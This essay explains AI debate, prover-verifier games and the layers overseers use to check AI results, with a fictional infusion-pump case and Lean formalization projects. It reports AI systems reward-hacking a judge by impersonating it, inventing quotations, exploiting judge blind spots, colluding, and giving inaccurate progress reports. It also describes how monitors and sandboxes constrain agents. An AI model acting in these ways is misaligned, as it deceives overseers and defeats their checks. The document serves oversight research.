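The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰).

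The test has two properties that every interactive proof needs. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (*completeness*), and no prover is likely to convince the verifier of a false one (*soundness*). A recording of the test, unlike a certificate, convinces nobody else, because the two friends could have agreed on the answers in advance.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such methods require an exact mathematical definition of the task. Shamir's result fails if some steps consult a "black box", such as a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is clear. Adding a second prover who competes with the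 first can solve this problem.

### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of structured debate for AI systems. Two debaters each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. A debater who abandons that line, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

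The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this claim with a theorem in which a fast computer program takes the person's place. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly, such as the factors of 8051. With two opposed debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave experiments to test whether people are good enough judges.

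### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A dispute over a long calculation shows how a judge can get by with so little reading. Alice reports the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then report the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If Bob agrees with it, the error must come later, and if he disagrees, it must come earlier. They repeat this on the half that contains the error. Suppose Alice went wrong at step 700,000 and all her later states are wrong too:

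| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint Alice reports | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Right, so the error comes later |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | Wrong, so the error comes earlier |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Right, so the error comes later |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | Wrong, so the error comes earlier |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | Right, so the error comes later |

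In every round the debaters agree about the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about the state at its end. After round 20 the stretch is a single step, which the judge carries out to see who is right. If Alice's calculation had been correct, Bob would have ended up disputing a correct step and lost. A calculation twice as long needs only one more round.

The judge never checks the other 1,048,575 steps, and can trust them only if Bob has done the whole calculation himself and wants to win. If Bob accepts Alice's result without checking it, his acceptance is no evidence that it is correct.

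Irving and colleagues imagine the same method applied to a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the *first* mistake, so she can't keep moving from one alleged error to another. The debate continues until the disputed inference is simple enough to judge by its form. If both sides accept that one object is the "left adjoint" of another and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who doesn't know the term can still see that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only appears to be logical.

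### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could find Alice's error in the calculation by doing it himself, but not every error can be found that way. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A test such as Miller–Rabin shows that the number is composite without finding a factor. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range where Alice's statement is true, and she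 wins. Narrowing the range to one number takes about a thousand rounds, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, because Alice's argument looks so different from an honest one. Their debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs, worried them more because the dishonest arguments looked just like honest ones. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long series of steps, nearly all of which check out. One debater says a fatal error is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere.

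Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which checking steps at random would probably expose any problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, ten random checks will find the flaw 1% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 300 steps are wrong, ten checks will catch a failed argument at least 97% of the time. Many good arguments aren't this robust. They add that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

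### Two repairs and what they assume

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, requires Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. The trick with RSA-2048 fails because Alice would have to write out a separate division for every possible factor. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

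This assumes that an argument in steps small enough for a person to judge exists, and that Alice can produce all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that such an argument may be far too long to write even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters also have to predict how people would judge each step.

People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks a person would have a 75% chance of finding a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed. The theorem covers tasks in which small changes in the probabilities of individual judgements change the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times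 as much. The number of human judgements needed depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. But the constants in the published protocol make that number impractically large, at many millions even when *K* is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

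Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice challenges is probably true, in which case Bob's figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

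However, Bob could say the same when all ten subclaims are true, and an honest Alice could then show only that each of his figures was slightly too low. The protocol therefore favours *stable* arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still do even if a tenth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument.

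Mathematical proofs are usually much less stable, because one false step can ruin them. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to them. In the calculation with 1,048,576 steps, both halves have to be right at each of 20 levels, so ρ is 2 and the guaranteed score is only about one in two million. Such a small advantage would hardly be detectable in training. Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, and with ten of them the formula includes a factor of about a billion.

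An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error. The proof that debate works therefore needed ordinary checking by other experts before it was right.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single prover because they doubt that one of two AI debaters will be truthful or that the two will be equally able. The verifier checks a sample of the human judgements on which the result depends. Their main protocols work only if the result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements are wrong. If the result depended on every judgement being right, the verifier would have to check them all. Dropping the second debater therefore doesn't remove the need for arguments that hold despite a few mistakes.

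### People and AI systems as judges

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was given only six pixels of each picture and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false answer at the start.

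Later tests used language. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had models debate questions about short stories, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, reports that debate was the only method tested that showed a significant improvement of this kind. But the debaters knew the story and the judge did not, so the results may reflect access to evidence more than better reasoning.

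Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the false statement.

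| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain from debate for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because they started at 41% accuracy and guessing at random between the two options would have raised that to 50%. The people with a single adviser started at about 50%, so guessing would not have helped them. Each figure also comes from only some of the 507 participants, who were spread over five experiments. Claude's drop in accuracy could be due to chance. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected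 theirs, so letting AI judges discuss a debate can make them less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's defence. The judges mainly got better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so an overseer might get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

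### Training a system to be checkable

Debate can also serve as a training method, which demands much more of the judge because the debaters learn what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the answers and was not trained on its mistakes. Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy later fell while its rewards kept rising.

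The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the same model also played a critic whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the 2.1-point gain in accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

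The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's answer. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will usually produce debaters that exploit the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the related worry that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate.

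Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had earlier trained a model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. The prover solved school arithmetic problems and earned rewards for convincing a small *verifier* model, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

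They then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the training had used only the small verifier. Training a model only to get the right answer had the opposite effect, and OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging that model's highly optimized solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than that model, a drawback that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by training a second model to rewrite the first one's solutions in a checkable form. It reports no loss of accuracy but has not yet measured the benefit to human readers.

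Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, perhaps because such a small model can't follow the solutions. It didn't make the verifier more robust when the two models were the same size, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The method also requires problems with known answers. In a small pilot study, people found the sneaky solutions harder to detect as training went on.

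### How much is proof and how much is persuasion

The theorems about debate prove that the honest side can win if the debaters are able enough and the judge decides the final step correctly. A program that carries out one step of a calculation can easily meet the judge's part of this condition. The result then deserves almost as much confidence as a certificate, provided that an able opponent really tried to find an error. When the judge is a person or a language model, nobody has proved that the condition holds, and the outcome depends partly on persuasion.

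A dishonest debater can exploit a judge even if the judge's average error rate is low. Suppose a judge is wrong about only one kind of step in a thousand. A random check would rarely land on that kind, but a debater who knows the weakness can choose a false step of that kind. As with a soundness bug in a proof checker, one such weakness is enough to get a false conclusion accepted, and a strong debater can find it by practising against the judge. A panel of judges helps only if its members don't share the weakness.

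None of these experiments combines human judges, debaters trained to win and a very large gap in ability. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others of several oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in skill, but it succeeded less often as the stronger side's lead grew. A more direct test could use mathematical claims that Lean has already settled. Researchers would give human judges long written arguments for true and false claims and hide the certificates. Some of the false arguments should contain flaws that the debaters can't locate, like the one about RSA-2048.

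The judges and questions would stay the same while the debaters grew stronger, from the judges' own level to that of the best available models. At each level, the debaters would be trained to win. Other judges would read the arguments without a debate. If debate works as Irving and colleagues hope, the judges' accuracy should keep rising with the debaters' strength. If accuracy rises and then falls while the judges remain just as confident, the turning point would show how large a gap in ability an overseer can allow.

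## Designing review among AI systems and human overseers

An overseer seldom receives a single claim of a single kind. Suppose an AI system writes new software for an infusion pump, a machine that feeds medicine into a patient's vein, and sends it to a hospital with a report that makes four claims:

- The function that calculates the dose never returns more than the limit a nurse has entered. A Lean proof comes with this claim.
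- The pump never delivers more than that limit. This claim also comes with a proof, which relies on a mathematical model of the pump's motor and flow sensor.
- Nurses will make fewer mistakes with the new alarm screen. The report argues for this over six pages.
- The AI system ran the software on 500 simulated patients without an overdose, and it will not change the software once the hospital has approved it.

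| Kind of claim | What to certify | Who reviews the rest | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully formal (the dose calculation) | The proof, using Comparator and at least one independent checker | Somebody who knows how nurses use pumps reads the formal statement and its definitions | The statement is wrong, or every checker has the same bug |
| Partly formal (the pump's behaviour) | The formal part, with a list of everything it assumes | An engineer compares the assumptions with the real motor and sensor | An assumption is false |
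| Informal argument (the alarm screen) | Any calculations and counterexamples | Reviewers who tend to miss different errors read it separately, and a person judges the steps they dispute | All the reviewers miss the same flaw, or a bad argument persuades them |
| Empirical report or promise (the tests and the later changes) | Who signed the report and which software ran | Somebody repeats some of the tests, and the hospital controls who can change the software | The tests were unrealistic, or the AI system gets around the controls |

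The hospital can sometimes replace a claim with one that is easier to check. If the pump accepts only updates signed with a key that the hospital's engineers hold, the hospital doesn't have to believe the promise about later changes. It can also test the alarm screen with twenty nurses instead of judging six pages of argument.

A person might need ten minutes to read the formal statement for the dose calculation, and programs can do the rest. The tick marks in Lean's editor are not enough to confirm a proof, because the bug that Trail of Bits found could produce misleading ones in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

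Partly formal claims are the easiest to overrate because readers may assume the whole claim is as certain as its formal part. The proof about the pump could be flawless even if the real sensor sticks whenever an air bubble passes. A similar gap arises in mathematics when a Lean proof assumes a published theorem as an axiom because the theorem is too hard to formalize. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, doesn't rule this out but thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list a proof's axioms, so an overseer can send each unusual one to someone who knows the relevant field.

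Reviewers of an informal argument should work separately, partly because AI systems that communicate may collude. Claude agents did so in some experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

### How AI agents divided up Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how dozens of AI agents can share a fully formal task. The work began on 7 August 2026 and took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. People sometimes suggested priorities, such as finishing the proof of a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

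Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in Claude's first, failed attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues designed for dividing up formal proofs (*Prove2Me*, 2026).

Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. An agent that can't prove a theorem outright can prove that it follows from some smaller statements, which then become tasks for other agents. In simplified outline, Fermat's Last Theorem follows from three statements:

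1. A solution to Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve with unusual properties, called a Frey curve.
2. Any such curve is *modular*, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
3. If the Frey curve were modular, there would also be a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist.

An agent can show that three statements together imply a theorem before anyone has proved them, and the kernel can check that step at once. Other agents then break down each of the three statements in the same way. A shared graph records which statements depend on which, so an agent can request one that is ready to prove. When the last open statement is proved, the platform marks every statement that depends on it as proved. On the evening of 17 August, these updates reached Fermat's Last Theorem within seconds.

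Before anyone tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma, which Claude had approved after cancelling a multiplication that can't be cancelled. On a clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so two times can be different even if their doubles are equal.

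The kernel would have rejected any proof of either lemma, so neither could have made the final theorem false. The agents would only have wasted time looking for a proof. An overseer can therefore use fairly unreliable AI reviewers for this job, as long as a kernel checks the result.

No kernel could check the agents' reports on their own progress, and some were very inaccurate. The agents expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

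### What the kernel and the people checked

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved after checking about 30,000 proofs separately, each time assuming that the smaller statements the proof used were true. Circular arguments could pass this check. If one proof assumes statement B to prove A, and another assumes A to prove B, both pass even though neither statement has been proved.

A team member asked in a chat that evening whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent explained what the platform hadn't checked and recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". An overseer should want this precision from every AI system, because an unqualified yes would have been premature by at least a day.

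The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof outside the platform. A day later it built them as a single Lean project, and the build would have failed if the theorem had depended on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib. A version of nanoda with small published changes to make it faster accepted the whole proof.

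Anyone who wants only Fermat's Last Theorem therefore has one line to read, and the project also derives Mathlib's version from it. People who want to use other parts of the proof have more to check. The proof contains theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but they cover only the special cases it needs. Anthropic quotes the project's documentation, which warns that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem" and that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

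Prove2Me normally requires more human review than this. Each project has a *captain*, who must confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the main intermediate results one at a time before the agents begin. People don't review the thousands of smaller lemmas. To help captains who can't read Lean, an AI agent that hasn't seen the original claim translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent noted that a statement about an Erdős problem included the case *n* = 0 and did not require its two sets of numbers to be related. The captain then has to decide whether the statement matches the original claim on those points.

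A formal proof also needs upkeep if people are going to build on it. By Claude's count, moving this one from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

In November, Martin (2026) described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* a second run with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. The team supplied 60 statements, including the final theorem, and one agent assigned work to the other 999. The agents tracked tasks in a shared database, and a grader checked their proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's. This comparison overstates the second run's advantage, because its agents also received the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

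A certificate doesn't show what else the agents did while looking for the proof. In the second run, each agent therefore worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. An overseer needs controls like these even if every theorem is correct.

### What 100 hours of reading can cover

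Agents and kernels can work around the clock, but the experts who read formal statements can't. Suppose an overseer has 100 hours of expert time and 600 results. Each formal statement takes 10 minutes to read and each full proof takes 10 hours, so reading everything would take 6,100 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

| Plan for the 100 hours | What the experts read | What nobody reads |
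|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 600 statements | 600 proofs |
| Proofs only | 10 proofs | 590 proofs and their statements |
| Half the time on each | 300 statements and 5 of their proofs | 300 statements and 595 proofs |

If all 600 proofs have passed the kernel and an independent checker, reading only the statements is a good plan for the experts. They lose little certainty about the steps, though they learn none of the proofs' ideas. They could spend any extra time on the few proofs whose methods somebody wants to reuse.

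Without certificates, it would be reckless for experts to read only the statements, because a clear statement can still be false. But reading full proofs wouldn't help much either. If one proof in ten has a flaw and a careful reader catches 80% of flaws, reading ten proofs will find an average of 0.8 of the 60 flaws. An overseer without certificates should usually ask for formal proofs before spending any expert time.

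The experts also have to decide whether to read each statement once or twice. Suppose 5% of the statements are wrong and a reader catches 70% of the wrong ones:

- If one expert reads each of the 600 statements, they catch 21 of the 30 errors and miss 9. About one accepted statement in 64 is wrong.
- If two experts separately read each of 300 statements and make independent mistakes, they catch all but 1.35 of 15 errors on average. About one accepted statement in 212 is wrong, but the other 300 statements, with another 15 errors, go unread.

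Reading half of the 600 results twice is better than reading all of them once if the overseer can hold back the other half, but not if people will use all 600 anyway. The choice also depends on how often the statements are wrong, which varies widely. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of formally proved statements were faithful to the original claims, while the newest models did much better on textbook statements.

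Some statements take longer than ten minutes to review. The definitions behind the formal classification of finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines. At ten seconds a line, reviewing them would take almost 16 hours, as long as reviewing 93 ordinary statements at ten minutes each.

OpenAI's October 2026 release would quickly use up the 100 hours available for review. About 252 of its theorems had Lean code that at least stated the main result, and reading those statements would take 42 hours. The remaining 58 hours would cover only five of the roughly 397 papers without any Lean code.

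The overseer could instead have AI reviewers search those papers for errors and ask the experts to judge only specific objections. At half an hour per objection, the experts could judge 116 in 58 hours. In the tests of AI reviewers, 81% of complaints were justified in one setting and 7% in another. The experts would confirm about 94 errors at the first rate and eight or nine at the second. No person would have read the papers that drew no objections, and the lack of objections would be weak evidence that those papers are right.

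### Claims that no proof can carry

The hospital still has to decide whether the AI system really ran its 500 simulations. A mathematical proof can't establish that something happened, and neither can it establish who sent a report. Developers of AI agents face this problem whenever agents from different companies deal with each other. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six bases for trust in such cases, and each protects against different things:

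| Basis for trust | What it involves | What it resists | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent describes itself | Honest confusion about what it offers | The agent can lie |
| Brief | Somebody signs a credential for the agent | Impersonation | The signer may be careless, or the agent may have changed |
| Proof | Cryptography or special hardware confirms a technical fact | Tampering, or swapping in different software | The right software can still give a wrong answer |
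| Stake | The agent's operator puts down a deposit | Fraud that earns less than it risks | Nobody may detect the fraud |
| Reputation | Others rate the agent's past work | Repeated bad work under one name | The ratings may be fake or concern easier work |
| Constraint | Software limits what the agent can do | Harmful actions outside the limits | The agent can still do harm within them |

An AI agent's identity is harder to define than a person's, because the same model can behave differently when another company runs it with different instructions. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card that covers the agent's developer, code and operator, and the setting in which it works. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would also include the model or software version, so that a new version can't inherit an old one's record.

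A receiver can know who an agent is without knowing what it is allowed to do. A draft framework published by the IETF, which develops internet standards, therefore separates identity from authorization and treats attestation, evidence and trust as further layers. The hospital might be certain that an update came from the pump maker's agent and still need to know whether the company had authorized that agent to send it.

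*Attestation* is evidence of which software ran. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that can run a program and sign a report identifying it. This partly answers the objection that a chatbot's users have only the company's word for which system is answering, though they would have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead. *TessIndex* (2026) uses such an environment to test whether agents can do what they advertise, then stores a receipt on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. The receipt shows that an agent passed a test, but not that the test was good or that the agent will behave the same way at work.

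Attestation would help the hospital with the 500 simulations, because a signed report could show that the simulation program ran and produced the stated results. Somebody would have to *replicate* the test to find out whether the simulated patients were realistic. Rerunning the same program would expose invented results, and a separately written simulation could also expose a mistake in the program.

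Replicating every report may take too many resources, so an overseer may have to choose a sample. If 5% of an AI system's reports are false, replicating the work behind 20 randomly chosen reports will catch at least one false report about 64% of the time. The overseer must keep the selection hidden from the AI system until the reports are submitted.

### Deposits and reputations

A *stake* is a deposit that an agent's operator loses if caught making a false report, which gives the operator a reason to be honest. Suppose a false report would earn the operator $1,000 if undetected and nothing if caught, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Cheating then earns an average of $900 minus a tenth of the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $9,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of getting caught were 50%, a deposit above $1,000 would be enough. Better checking therefore reduces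 the deposit needed. A deposit can't prevent honest mistakes, and no realistic sum would make up for a patient's death.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for agents with no previous relationship, tries to match the check to what is at risk. For ordering a pizza, one of its examples, feedback from earlier clients may be enough. For more serious tasks, such as its example of medical diagnosis, the standard provides for validators who put down a deposit and repeat the work, cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and reports from trusted execution environments.

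Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied how people used the standard on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
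| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The system forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening more accounts. Most feedback was not linked to a verifiable transaction, and a single extreme score could change an agent's average. The standard's registry of independent checks, meant for serious tasks, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. These results are evidence against cheap, open ratings, but they don't test the stronger checks.

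Even honest ratings can mislead an overseer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones would have an overall success rate of 98% after 980 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, even though it fails half of the hard tasks. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends a profile with several measures instead of a single score. An overseer would also want separate results for tasks of different difficulty.

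Whoever calculates such a score could do so dishonestly. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) considers the related problem of how members of a marketplace can tell whether its owner follows the published admission rules. Kroehl, whose company runs a commercial trust system for agents, proposes checking this with a fixed calculation on public records that any member can repeat. The calculation also requires participants from several independent groups, which makes fake members more expensive. Repeating it would expose an owner who misreported the result, but it can't show that the records are true, since two agents could both sign a record of a sale that never took place.

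### Standards for accepting results

The Lean community began discussing standards for AI-written proofs of open problems before the large releases of 2026. In a discussion he started in December 2025, Rute asked for clear guidance on what counts as a proof, thorough testing of Comparator, and agreed-upon challenge files for well-known problems. These files should import nothing outside Mathlib, so that people have fewer new definitions to check. At the time, one collection of formal conjectures depended on more than 4,000 lines of extra Lean code.

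Some proofs in a paper about the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 turned out to be invalid. When one of Lean's search commands failed, a bug could make the command fill the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, without showing the usual warning. Listing the axioms behind each proof would have revealed the placeholder.

Timothy Chow argued in the same discussion that a famous conjecture is much easier to handle than an ordinary lemma in a new paper. Experts can agree on a formal version of the conjecture in advance, whereas the lemma's referee must compare the Lean version with the text and may not know Lean. He also wanted people to say what kind of opponent a check should withstand, since an AI system that exploits subtle bugs is a different threat from a person who won't admit a mistake. The discussion produced no binding standard, but the people who checked the proof of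 the Riemann hypothesis eleven months later used a reference file, Comparator and a list of axioms, much as Rute had recommended.

Mathlib sets a stricter condition for code that others will build on. Contributors have to disclose their use of language models and understand everything an AI wrote for them, as Claude noted when Anthropic asked what might keep its Fermat proof out of the library. Nobody could currently meet that condition for the proof's 13 million lines. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 contributions waiting, so its reviewers would have had little time for the proof.

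Some mathematicians object to how AI companies choose problems as well as how they check the answers. On 11 September 2026, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration calling the companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks harmful to mathematics and its community. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry that rushed announcements can come before people understand the results and assign credit. But they doubt that using AI on famous problems is itself harmful, and they point out that anyone with access to the models can now do it. Review would therefore still be needed even if a few companies showed restraint.

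Tao expects journals to use AI tools as filters, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. A filter could flag a paper that lacks adequate verification, fails to credit earlier work or makes no sense, sparing experts from reading it. He thinks journals still need human referees, because passing a filter doesn't replace acceptance by other mathematicians. Wrongly flagging a good paper does limited harm if the author can appeal to a person. But if a journal published every paper that passed the filter, nobody would be responsible for noticing that a correct theorem was trivial, already known or different from the one in the paper's title.
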